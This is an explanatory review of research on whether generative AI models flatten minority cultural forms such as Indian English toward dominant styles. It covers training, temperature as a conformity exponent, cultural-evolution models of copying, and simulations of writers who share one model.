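# Do Generative Models Flatten Minority Cultural Forms Toward Dominant Styles?

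## What flattening means and how it can be measured

Generative models, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of existing work to produce new text, images or music. These collections contain far more American English than Nigerian English, and far more of some musical traditions, visual conventions and moral outlooks than of others. Researchers have therefore asked whether the models pull culture toward whatever is already common. They call this suspected effect homogenization, monoculture or flattening, but they do not always mean the same thing by these terms.

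### How a generative model learns and answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to make predictions, so that the token that actually followed gets a slightly higher probability next time. After "kindly do the", a model trained on many Indian office letters would give "needful" a high probability, while a model trained on few would give something else a higher probability.

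To answer a request, the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a lower temperature favors tokens that were already likely, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94 and 6 percent. The model can still produce the less likely token, but users will see it less often. Image and music generators work differently, but they also learn which patterns occur together in a collection of examples and use randomness to produce new images or music.

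A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to make it a useful assistant. In preference training, people compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. Because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Whereas pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each form appears in the data, preference training rewards it for producing what raters like best, so a form that raters usually rank second may hardly appear at all.

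### Dominant and minority forms

A cultural form is a learned way of doing something that people pass on, such as a dialect feature, a story pattern, a musical scale, or a value. The dominant form is the more common variant in the data or population being studied, and a minority form is a less common one.

Indian English shows why "at issue" belongs in the definition. India has over 125 million English speakers, the second largest English-speaking population of any country, according to *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020). Yet *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found few Indian pages in C4, a widely used training corpus filtered from an April 2019 web snapshot. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 percent of the pages sampled, and servers in India hosted only 3.4 percent as many pages as those in the United States. Filtering can further reduce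 a dialect's share of a corpus. A list of banned words, meant to keep obscene pages out of C4, removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English.

Server location is a rough guide to a site's origin, since many Indian sites are hosted abroad. Common Crawl, whose web archive supplied the snapshot, reports that addresses ending in .in made up 0.65 percent of one 2025 crawl, compared with 2.14 percent for .uk. This newer count covers all languages and misses Indian sites under .com. Neither figure measures Indian English directly, but both are consistent with the conclusion that a form many millions of people use daily can be a minority form in training data.

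The choice of population matters within India too. *Common to Whom?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about customs in five Indian regions without naming a region. An even split would give each region about 20 percent of the answers, but every model picked Central and North Indian practices more often than that. A North Indian custom can therefore be a minority form on the web as a whole and still dominate a model's output about India.

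### Three separate claims

A default is what a model produces when the request names no culture, dialect or style. The most modest claim about flattening is that defaults are close to the dominant form. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, tested this claim with 1,813 pairs of American and British variants, including spellings such as -ize and -ise. American forms outnumbered British ones in all six pretraining corpora they examined and in all 21 datasets from later training stages. Models also wrote mostly American English when prompted in neutral English. Asking for British English shifted the output but did not always remove the American default. The study did not test Indian English, but the finding is also relevant to writers in India and Nigeria, where schools, courts and newspapers inherited British conventions.

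Narrowing, by contrast, means less variety in a model's output, or in people's work, than in the human material used for comparison. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses the available training data for the task as that material. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) separates lost variety caused by gaps in the data from lost variety caused by a model's failure to reproduce what the data does contain. The second kind includes mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same few answers where many would be suitable. A comparison with the training data can detect only the second kind, because a dialect missing from the data would be missing from both the data and the output. To detect gaps in the data, a researcher needs a wider sample of human work.

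Displacement, the strongest claim, is a change in what people themselves write, make or hear, away from a minority form.

A hypothetical example shows how the claims differ. Suppose a region's musicians write 100 songs a year, 80 in style A and 20 in style B, and a model learns from exactly these songs. When asked for "a song" 100 times, the model returns 80 in A and 20 in B. It defaults to the dominant style, but its output has the same mix of styles as the region's music. If someone then lowers the temperature and the model returns 94 songs in A and 6 in B, its output has narrowed. This resembles what researchers of cultural evolution call conformist transmission, in which people copy the most common variant more often than its share would predict. The region's music has not changed in either case. If the B musicians ignore the model, or ask it for style B by name, they will still write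 20 songs in style B the next year.

Displacement can also happen when the model does no narrowing. If only the 20 B songwriters start using the faithful model, and each accepts the first song it returns, about 16 of their songs will be in A and 4 in B. The region then moves from 80–20 to 96–4, even though the model reproduced its data perfectly. Displacement therefore depends heavily on who uses a model and how much of the work they leave to it, neither of which can be determined by inspecting the model.

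### The worry, and the uses of convergence

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) join the three claims into a loop. Their article reviews work in linguistics, psychology and computer science, and the journal labels it as opinion. They argue that models learn the statistical regularities of data in which some languages and ideologies are overrepresented, and that training further strengthens the frequent patterns. The result leans toward the norms of English-speaking, well-off populations in the Global North. People then use the same few models for writing and problem-solving and adopt the models' patterns, and what they write becomes training data for later models.

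The authors expect language, perspectives and reasoning to become less varied. They argue that language models differ from earlier technologies such as books, because a reader has to absorb and adapt what a book teaches, while a language model supplies finished wording and arguments. They add that groups whose members reason in different ways can solve problems better than groups of the most able individuals. Personal style can also carry medical information, since dropped articles and auxiliary verbs can be an early sign of Alzheimer's disease, and software that polishes a patient's writing could remove that sign.

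Some links in this loop have more support than others. Sourati and colleagues cite experiments that found short-term effects. In some, people who used ChatGPT produced ideas more like one another's, and in others, people who wrote with a deliberately opinionated model moved toward its opinion. They say that longitudinal studies of how years of reliance affect thinking are lacking. The loop as a whole is a hypothesis that joins separately tested parts.

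They also don't treat all convergence as harmful. Too much variety makes it harder to communicate and coordinate, and a common standard reduces that difficulty. Someone writing to a stranger abroad may well want "do the needful" replaced with a phrase the stranger knows. A standard language can also shield speakers from prejudice against their dialect, and removing personal markers from a text makes its author harder to profile.

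Low variety in a model's answers is a loss only where different answers would have served people better. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort tasks by the kind of variation a user would find meaningful. A model should give the same answer every time it is asked which Spanish-speaking country is largest. A request to name any Spanish-speaking country has many correct answers, and a request for a riddle leaves nearly everything open.

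### Omission, stereotype and restyling

Omission is the plainest way for a minority form to go missing from a model's output. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) asked language-model applications which city to visit for a given interest, such as art or museums. None of the 280 responses named a city in Central, Western or Eastern Africa. London was the only Northern European city named, so omission can also affect places within a well-represented region.

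In other cases the form appears as a stereotype, which Qadri and colleagues call simplification. Their applications recommended Southern Asia mainly to travellers who asked about spirituality. In a second test, annotators coded the themes in 2,500 model-written descriptions of 50 cities. Nine of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture least were in Africa and Asia, as were seven of the ten whose descriptions mentioned the economy most. Counting how often each region appears would not detect this simplification.

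Restyling keeps the content and replaces the form. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an Indian office email that reads "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest." A model's more "professional" version, "Please complete the task & respond promptly," keeps the instruction but drops the respectful "kindly" and two Indian English idioms. Restyling is easy to overlook because automated tests of whether a rewrite preserves meaning tend to score such a sentence well. Counting surviving words can also miss what was lost. In some rewrites "kindly" stayed but, by the researchers' reading, no longer expressed respect for rank. They tested five small open models and did not ask speakers of Indian English how the rewrites struck them.

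Whether any of this amounts to a loss depends on what the output should have contained. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) requires anyone who alleges erasure to identify what was erased, the information the output should have reflected, and a better alternative. That alternative must do less to repeat a social or historical pattern the critic considers harmful. A summary that omits a person's nationality does not erase it if the original never mentioned it. Similarly, American spelling in a reply to an American is not evidence of how a model treats Indian English.

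### What each kind of study can test

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) points out that researchers look for sameness within one model, across models, and in work that people produce with a model's help. Evidence of sameness at one level does not establish it at another. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) objects that most of the studies it reviews compare purely machine-written text with purely human text. That comparison can show narrowing in a model's output, but not necessarily in work written with its help, because people may edit the model's suggestions, reject them or ask for something else.

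| Kind of study | What it compares | Claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with neutral requests | A model's default and the shares in data or a population | The default sits near the dominant form | Whether people adopt the default |
| Repeated sampling | Many outputs and human work on the same task | Model output is narrower | Whether people's work changes |
| Comparison across training stages | A model before and after a stage such as preference training | That stage adds to the narrowing | Whether people's work changes |
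| Experiment with people | Work with and without a model, by random assignment | Using the model displaces a form in the short run | Whether the change lasts |
| Observation over time | Everyday work before and after models spread | People's culture has changed | How much of the change models caused |
| Theory and simulation | Outcomes under different assumed rules of copying | Displacement would follow from a given rule | Whether people follow the rule |

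Randomly assigning people to write with or without a model lets researchers attribute differences in their writing to the model, as in an experiment with Indian and American writers. Observational studies can cover more people and more years, but schooling, fashion and other software also change over that time, which makes the model's effect hard to isolate.

Every design except pure theory also needs a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure can decide the result. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* describes diversity roughly as average rarity: an output is rare if the model seldom produces it or anything like it. People disagree about which outputs are alike. Jain and colleagues had volunteers judge whether paired answers differed in a way that mattered. Counts of shared vocabulary correlated only moderately with these judgments (about 0.65), while language models that were told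 which kind of variation the task called for reached about 0.9.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, shows that two measures can give very different results on the same material. He analysed 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often set a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a result repeatable, and 42 was already a favourite because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. After ChatGPT's release, the monthly growth in 42's share roughly tripled, and by May 2026 it appeared in 91.9 percent of the programs that set a seed. The wording of the code within each contest also grew more alike over time, but the approaches to the problem did not. Approaches were slightly more similar in contests with more AI-written code, though this association was about half as strong as the one for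 wording. Kaggle also gives its contestants unusual reasons to differ.

Burtch attributes the split to delegation. A programmer tells the assistant which algorithm to use but not which seed, so the model supplies it. If the same holds for prose, then spelling and polite formulas are more vulnerable to flattening than plots or arguments, because few people think to specify them.

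## Theory: how copying the majority removes minority forms

If an AI model slightly overuses common choices, such as the number 42 in code, the effect matters more if people or later models copy its output. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how ideas, skills and customs pass from person to person, use simple mathematical models of repeated copying. In some of these models, a minority form disappears even though nobody dislikes it. Whether it disappears depends on the exact rule people follow when copying.

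### Boyd and Richerson's model

In research on cultural evolution, a conformist is someone who is disproportionately likely to copy the majority, not just anyone who does what most others do. If 60 percent of a town eats with chopsticks, a newcomer who imitates one random resident has a 60 percent chance of using chopsticks. This is called unbiased copying, whereas a conformist's chance would be higher than 60 percent.

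Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson turned this idea into a model in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. *Model 5*, an online programming tutorial, rebuilds it step by step. A population has two forms, A and B, which might be two ways of ending a letter. Each member of a new generation looks at three random people from the previous one. Someone who sees three users of A adopts A, and someone who sees none adopts B. If two of the three use A, an unbiased copier would adopt it with probability 2/3, but a conformist adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one of the three uses A, the conformist's probability is 1/3 − D/3 instead of 1/3. Averaging over all possible trios gives

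p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the share of the population that uses A in one generation, and p′ is its share in the next. D is the strength of conformity. At D = 0 copying is unbiased, and at D = 1 everyone adopts the form that most of their three examples use. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks to zero as either form takes over, because people who see only one form have no alternative to copy. The factor 2p − 1 sets the direction of change, since it is negative when less than half the population uses A and positive when more than half does.

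Suppose A starts at 30 percent and D is 0.5. The change in the first generation is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.4), or −0.042, so A's share falls to about 26 percent. It falls to 21 percent in the next generation and is below 1 percent by the ninth. A declines because, at the start, 44 percent of learners see exactly one user of A in their trio and only 19 percent see exactly two, so the penalty for being outnumbered applies more than twice as often as the bonus for being in the majority.

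The share stops changing at 0, 0.5 and 1, which are called equilibria. Only 0 and 1 are stable. At an even split the bonuses and penalties cancel, but a share of 0.49 falls each generation and a share of 0.51 rises. When D is 0.5, the distance from an even split at first grows by about a quarter per generation. The initial majority therefore takes over regardless of its merits, and two populations that follow the same rule can end up with opposite customs because one started just below half and the other just above.

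When more than two forms compete, the most common one can take over without starting as a majority. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extended the model to any number of forms and proved that the most common one takes over under pure conformity. If three forms start at 40, 35 and 25 percent, for example, the 40 percent form eventually displaces the other two. With D at 0.5, the 35 percent form gains slightly in the first generation as the rarest form loses share, but later it declines too.

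### The conformity exponent

A second version of the model does without the trios and lets each person respond to the shares in the whole population. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, use it to study how migrants and their host societies influence each other. If form A has a share of x, the probability that a person adopts it is

P(A) = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f)

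f is the conformity exponent. At f = 1 the formula returns x, which is unbiased copying. At f = 2 the formula squares both shares and rescales them to add up to 1, so a form with a 30 percent share falls to about 16 percent. Written as odds, a 20 percent share is 1 to 4, and each round of copying raises the odds to the power f.

Even weak conformity removes a minority form if it continues long enough. Kunst and Mesoudi show that an exponent (f) of 1.1 is enough for the initially more common form to take over completely. Under the formula, a form that starts at 30 percent would drop below 1 percent after 18 rounds at f = 1.1, and after three rounds at f = 2.

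Researchers can also estimate f from observed behavior. *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour* (2020), which adapts the rule from work by McElreath and colleagues, counts an estimate as evidence of conformity if its entire 95 percent confidence interval lies above 1. In *Quo nomine vis vocari?*, Lappo and Rosenberg (2026) tested various exponents against the names of 265 popes, using a model that also lets a new pope choose a name no earlier pope had used. An exponent of 2 fitted the early record but was too conformist for the later one, which exponents of 1.11 and 1.25 fitted. Those lower exponents were not conformist enough for the early record. Unbiased copying was also consistent with the data at many points, so the papal record supports at most modest conformity over the long run.

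### Other ways to copy

Unbiased copying does not protect rare forms either. If 20 of 100 musicians play style B, and each year every musician copies the style a random colleague played the year before, then on average 20 will play B the next year, but the actual number typically differs from 20 by about four. These chance changes accumulate over the years until everyone plays one style, after which copying alone can't bring the other back.

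A form with share p is eventually lost with probability 1 − p if nothing reintroduces it. If the process ran many times from the same start, B's average share across the runs would stay at 20 percent, because the expected change each year is zero. Every run ends with B at either zero or 100 percent, so B must take over in 20 percent of the runs and vanish in the other 80 percent.

Researchers call this process cultural drift. According to *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman modeled it mathematically with a standard model of chance from population genetics. Drift is slow in large populations. Among a million musicians, the typical yearly change would be 0.04 percentage points, whereas the pull of conformity in Boyd and Richerson's equation does not depend on population size. However, *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* notes that a few people with outsized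 influence shrink the effective size of a population. Music in a country whose musicians all copy the same few stars may therefore drift as quickly as it would in a much smaller population.

Anticonformists adopt a rare form more often than its share would predict, which corresponds to a negative D or an exponent below 1. With D at −0.5, a 30 percent form rises to about 34 percent in one generation. In the simplest version of the model, all forms end up with equal shares. Denton and colleagues show that when learners see more examples, the shares may instead cycle or fluctuate chaotically. Popes' choices of name are a real example. After a period dominated by Johns and Benedicts, 13 of the 17 popes from 1046 to 1144 were the second to bear their name, and Lappo and Rosenberg's tests found anticonformity in the surrounding centuries. Kunst and Mesoudi suggest that some minority groups avoid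 the majority's customs because a distinctive custom shows who belongs to the group and whom its members can count on for support.

Under prestige bias, people copy famous or respected individuals, so a form's success depends on who uses it. A dialect word that only a few people know can spread if a popular singer is one of them. Under content bias, people may prefer a form for its own qualities, such as being easier to say, more useful or more striking, however many others already use it.

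*Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* (Claidière, Bowler and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment at Edinburgh Zoo that separated content bias from the effect of how common each kind of answer was. Visitors could answer questions about animals and science by writing or drawing on a card, beside a wall that displayed 16 earlier answers. The researchers varied the share of written cards on display from none to all. When half the displayed cards were written, 66 percent of the new ones were too. Even when every displayed card was a drawing, 36 percent of visitors wrote. The share of visitors who wrote rose nearly linearly with the share of written cards on display, with an added preference for writing.

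*Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, which reports an earlier round of the experiment, predicts the effect of that preference over time. If staff started with only drawings and then filled each new wall with a random sample of the latest cards, writing would gradually rise to about 80 percent. A content bias can thus turn a minority form into the majority, which conformity alone cannot do because it only strengthens the form that is already ahead.

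In attraction, people change what they copy, and the changes tend in the same direction. Someone who retells a story may replace an odd detail with a more familiar one, so different stories come to resemble each other after many retellings. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people learned a mathematical relationship from the previous participant's answers. Within four rounds, the answers settled on a rising straight line, whatever the starting relationship. Unlike conformity and drift, attraction can therefore produce a form that nobody in the original population used.

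*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* reports similar effects in chains of language models, where each model receives a text and passes a new version to the next. Biases too small to notice in one output could add up along the chain. Open-ended instructions produced a stronger pull than constrained ones.

### What keeps minority forms alive

Most real populations keep some variety, so the simple models must leave something out, such as innovation. No pope took a new name between 914 and 1978, but John Paul I and Francis then did. Lappo and Rosenberg estimate that the chance of a new name at the most recent election was about 13 percent. People can also innovate by using old recordings, for instance, to revive a form that has disappeared. But conformity works against a revived form just as it did before. With D at 0.5, the form loses about half its share each generation while it is rare.

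The people around an innovator can change that outcome. *A model of grassroots changes in linguistic systems* (Pierrehumbert, Stonedahl and Daland, 2014) simulated networks of 256 speakers who chose between an established expression and a new one. Some speakers liked novelty and others resisted it, in equal measure overall. When the people closest to the innovator liked novelty, new expressions often spread widely, most often when speakers exaggerated the common choice only moderately.

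Migration can also sustain a minority form by bringing in new users. With D at 0.5 in Boyd and Richerson's equation, a form that starts at 30 percent falls to about 15 percent and stays there if newcomers who all use it replace 5 percent of the population each generation. If they replace 6 percent, the form slowly takes over. Conformity can therefore keep a form in the minority when the inflow is small enough, whereas under unbiased copying any steady one-way inflow would eventually make the form dominant.

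Boundaries between groups protect a minority form because people see the majority in their own group rather than the majority in the whole population. Suppose 30 percent of a country uses a dialect word. In one region, which holds 30 percent of the population, 80 percent of people use it, compared with about 9 percent elsewhere. If people conform to the country as a whole, the word disappears. If they conform only to their own region, eventually everyone in that region uses the word and nobody elsewhere does, so its national share stays at 30 percent. Consistent with this, Kunst and Mesoudi cite evidence that immigrants' values move less toward those of the majority when more people from their own group live nearby.

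People also have good reason to be selective about whom they conform to. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which copying the majority disadvantages learners who differ from the people they observe, because what suits these learners is rare in that group. Under some conditions, learners in the model evolve to adjust their copying according to how similar others seem to them. A speaker of Indian English who accepts a language model's default wording cannot choose whose majority that wording reflects, except by naming the dialect in the request.

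Groups can also maintain their customs by rewarding members who follow them and punishing those who don't. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, compared several explanations for lasting differences between groups. In their model, biases that all people share can override conformity and pull every group toward the same custom, but norm reinforcement can still maintain different customs, including arbitrary ones.

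### Temperature as a conformity exponent

The conformity exponent also describes how temperature affects a language model's choices. This link appears to be unpublished, so it is derived below from research on culture and the mathematics of sampling.

For each possible next token, a language model calculates a raw score called a logit. Mistral AI's documentation gives the standard formula for turning these scores into probabilities, which divides each score y by the temperature T, raises the constant e to the result, and divides by the total over all tokens. A token's probability is therefore proportional to e^(y/T), which equals (e^y)^(1/T). Since e^y is proportional to the token's probability at a temperature of 1, changing the temperature raises each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

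If a model has only two forms to choose from, and one has a share of x at a temperature of 1, its new share is

x^(1/T) / (x^(1/T) + (1 − x)^(1/T))

This is Kunst and Mesoudi's formula with f = 1/T. A temperature of 1 corresponds to unbiased copying, a lower one to conformity and a higher one to anticonformity. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the more likely form every time.

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent in the formula is 2, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 16. This is why the share in the earlier example fell from 20 percent to about 6 percent. If a second model learned these new shares exactly and also ran at 0.5, the odds would become 1 to 256, or a share of 0.4 percent. The table applies the formula to other temperatures.

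| Temperature | Conformity exponent | Share of a 20% form after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 28% | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 18% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6% | 0.4% |

Temperatures of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to the two exponents that fitted the later papal record, so a model at these settings would over-represent common forms about as much as the popes did. Guo and colleagues used 0.8 as the default when they retrained models on their own output, which can also lose rare forms in other ways. They describe a lower temperature as a tighter bottleneck in transmission.

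The closest precedent is a simulation by Pierrehumbert and colleagues, in which a temperature sets how strongly speakers exaggerate the common form. They rejected the usual temperature formula because, when applied to a speaker's estimate of how common a form is, it cannot reproduce people who simply match the frequencies they hear. In Pierrehumbert and colleagues' formula, speakers approach an exact match only as the temperature approaches infinity. Language models avoid the problem with the usual formula because their logits act as logarithms of probabilities, so a temperature of 1 gives an exact match.

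The derivation holds exactly for a single choice between two tokens, but real forms rarely come down to one such choice. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) stresses that temperature acts on each token given the tokens before it, not on whole texts. This can even reverse the result. Suppose a minority form has a 40 percent share and always begins with the same token, while the dominant form has a 60 percent share and begins with one of three other equally likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the minority form's share rises to 57 percent because its opening token is the most likely one.

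For the same reason, a low temperature can suppress a form after a neutral request but reinforce it after a request that already contains it. If a user's message is full of Indian English, the model may give "needful" a 90 percent chance after "kindly do the", and a temperature of 0.5 would raise that chance to about 99 percent.

Another limit is that the starting share is the model's estimate, not the population's actual share. If 20 percent of people use a form but the model has learned a share of 5 percent, a temperature of 0.5 reduces it to 0.3 percent. Sharpening causes most of the proportional loss, but the gap in the data makes the loss far more severe. Preference training can shift the starting share again, for instance through typicality bias, which is raters' tendency to favor familiar text.

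A temperature of 0.5 is not typical either. Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026), a blog post, explains that products often use 1 because it leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, though companies do not fully explain how they chose their defaults. At 1, sampling adds no conformity, so any narrowing must have another cause.

Some sameness seems to have other causes. Lee and Jeon (2025) examined six language models that portrayed members of some social groups as more alike than members of others. They found that the models' uncertainty about the next token differed very little between the groups, which they argue explains why changing the temperature does not remove the bias.

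### Inferring conformity from its results

According to Manning and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on how often people copy like conformists. In some experiments, adults and older children adopted the majority's choice more often than its share predicted, while other studies of adults found no such tendency. The zoo visitors copied almost in proportion to what they saw. Laboratory studies may also make conformity unusually easy, since participants often see at a glance how many others chose each option.

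Outside the laboratory, researchers have often looked for conformity by plotting the probability that an individual adopts a form against the form's share in the group. Unbiased copying gives a straight line, while conformity gives an S-shaped curve that lies below the line when the form is rare and above it when the form is common.

Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, challenged the practice of inferring conformity from an S-shaped curve. They simulated groups of 100 individuals under ten conditions, most of them without a conformist rule. Two of the rules without conformity also produced S-shaped curves: one in which everyone preferred the same form, and one in which everyone copied at random from a small fixed set of individuals. A small set tends to be more uniform than the whole population, so the form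 that is common overall is often even more common among those being copied.

Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) replied in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* that the first result was an artifact. Every simulation had started with an even split, and the preferred form then became more common. Runs that favored A therefore produced the right half of the graph, and runs that favored B the left half. Each set of runs gave a straight line, but the two lines had different slopes and together looked something like an S. The S disappeared when the starting shares were more varied. They concluded that an S-shaped curve is still good evidence of conformity.

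In *Reply to 'Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission'* (2018), Acerbi and colleagues accepted the explanation but answered that real studies also pool their groups, and that small groups with a few leaders are common. They argued that the curve in a well-known study of conformity in great tits could have arisen without conformity, but withdrew that inference as incorrect in a 2019 *Author Correction*. The correction does not affect their general point that the curve supports conformity only after researchers have ruled out shared preferences and selective copying.

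Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017) reached a similar view in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*. They simulated different routes of learning, such as from parents, peers or older people, and found that changes in the population over time distinguished the routes better than a snapshot did. They recommend using such data to rule out explanations that don't fit, rather than to identify the single process responsible.

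Homogeneous output from an AI model is weaker evidence of conformity than an S-shaped curve, because it supplies only one point on the graph. Suppose American spellings make up 70 percent of the published training corpus and 84 percent of a model's output. The model is not reproducing the proportions of the published corpus. Conformity with an exponent of 2 would explain the difference, but so would a content bias in which the model accepts every American spelling but only three in seven British ones, and draws again after each rejection. The same figure could also arise without any bias in copying, if filtering made the data actually used in training more American than the published corpus.

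Testing words that have the British spelling in 70 percent of the data could separate the first two explanations. For these words, conformity would reduce the American share from 30 to about 16 percent, while the content bias would raise it to 50 percent. Audits that test only cases in which the American form is more common can't tell these explanations apart, however many examples they include.

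De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on groups of interacting models in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They told a model which of two opinions each member of a group held and asked it to choose one. By varying the split for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, they measured the pull of the majority separately from the model's own leaning, and found that both affected its choice. Groups of 50 copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split came to agree on gender self-identification over biological sex classification, but when about 90 percent started with the second opinion, that opinion almost always won. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the model leaned toward renewables, and the groups settled on them from every starting split.

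These models were responding to opinions in a prompt. How a model responds to the share of each form in its training data is a separate question. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of the same forms.

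## Theory and simulation: what happens when many people share one model

Boyd and Richerson's learners copy one another, whereas writers who use the same language model take many of their suggestions from that model. Developers may later train the model on what those writers produced. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) worked out mathematically where this could lead in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*.

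### Writers who share an assistant

Thejaswi and colleagues represent a writer's style as a set of probabilities over linguistic features, such as word choices and sentence patterns. If only two forms compete, a style is simply how often the writer uses one of them. Each writer also has a preferred style, which never changes. At every step, the writer moves part of the way toward a target:

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × the model's style

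Thejaswi and colleagues call λ (lambda) "conformity". It sets how much weight writers give to the model's style, from 0, where they ignore the model, to 1, where they adopt its style completely. Unlike the conformity exponent, λ does not make writers favor whatever is common.

The model may have a fixed style, developers may keep retraining it on everyone's writing, or each writer may have a personalized version that learns partly from that writer's own text.

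Suppose that minority writers, who produce 5 percent of all text, prefer a dialect form 90 percent of the time, while everyone else prefers it 10 percent of the time. Every writer has a λ of 0.6. If a fixed model uses the form 10 percent of the time, the minority writers end up using it 42 percent of the time (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 10), while the other writers stay at 10 percent.

A retrained model changes until it uses the form as often as the average writer does. In this example it settles at 14 percent, whatever its initial style. The minority writers then end up at 44.4 percent and the others at 12.4 percent. Under both arrangements the gap between the groups shrinks from 80 percentage points to 32, because a λ of 0.6 removes 60 percent of any difference between two writers.

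| Arrangement | Minority writers | Other writers | Gap in points | Share of all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 90% | 10% | 80 | 14% |
| Fixed model | 42% | 10% | 32 | 11.6% |
| Retrained on everyone | 44.4% | 12.4% | 32 | 14% |
| Personalized, two-thirds own text | 64.7% | 11.3% | 53.3 | 14% |
| Personalized, only own text | 90% | 10% | 80 | 14% |

With the retrained model, the minority writers use the form half as often as before and the others use it slightly more. Its share of all text stays the same, so a researcher who counted the form in all published text would find no change.

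The form's share of all text holds steady only if everyone conforms equally. Minority writers might conform more, perhaps because teachers or employers judge their English more harshly. If their λ were 0.9 and everyone else's stayed at 0.6, the retrained model would settle at using the form 11 percent of the time. Minority writers would use it only 19 percent of the time, and its share of all text would fall from 14 to 11 percent.

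Personalization weakens the pull because a minority writer's model has partly learned that writer's style. If a fraction ρ (rho) of the new training text comes from the writer, the gap ends at (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) of its original size. With ρ at two-thirds, the minority writer's model uses the form about 48 percent of the time instead of 14 percent. With ρ at 1, the model eventually matches the writer's preferred style and no longer pulls the writer away from it.

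This protection assumes that writers have a preference of their own that the model cannot change. A student who learned to write with an assistant might not have one. The equations also leave out the influence of editors, friends and other reading.

In simulations of 100 writers and ten features, Thejaswi and colleagues found that about three times as much diversity remained with full personalization as with none. The retrained shared model left less diversity than the fixed one. They attribute this to differences in λ between writers and to a property of their diversity measure. They did not estimate λ or ρ from real writers, so their simulations and the percentages in the table are not forecasts for any actual dialect.

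### Why writers may conform too much

In a second part of the analysis, Thejaswi and colleagues let writers choose their own λ and give them three motives. Writers gain from being close to the standard (b), which makes their text easier to read and may please reviewers. They lose by departing from their preferred style (c), and they value being distinguishable from other writers (θ).

If everyone has the same values and b is larger than θ, each writer does best with

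λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

The formula for the level that is best for the group subtracts θ twice, and the level is zero if b is 2θ or less. The second θ appears because a contrast between two writers benefits both, but each considers only their own benefit when deciding how far to conform.

For example, when b is 2.5 and both c and θ are 1, individuals choose a λ of 0.6, although 0.33 would be better for the group. Thejaswi and colleagues define the price of monoculture as the diversity at the group's best λ divided by the diversity at the λ individuals choose. They measure diversity by squared differences, so the price here is (0.67/0.4)², or about 2.8. Writers who refuse to conform also lose, because the others now offer less contrast.

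The price is 1 if nobody values distinctiveness, and convergence is then useful standardization. It can be arbitrarily high if writers value distinctiveness far more than keeping to their preferred style.

The formulas fit an individual author's voice better than a dialect. They assume that each writer departs from the model's style in a direction unrelated to anyone else's, but speakers of a dialect depart from it in the same direction. Speakers may also value a dialect because it makes them sound like one another, and the formulas don't include this benefit. Each speaker who abandons a dialect may well make it less useful to the rest, but showing this would require different payoffs.

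### Iterated learning

Preferences can also change between generations. Suppose that young writers in the earlier example prefer whatever style their own group currently writes in. The gap would then shrink by 60 percent with each generation, from 80 points to 32, 13 and then 5.

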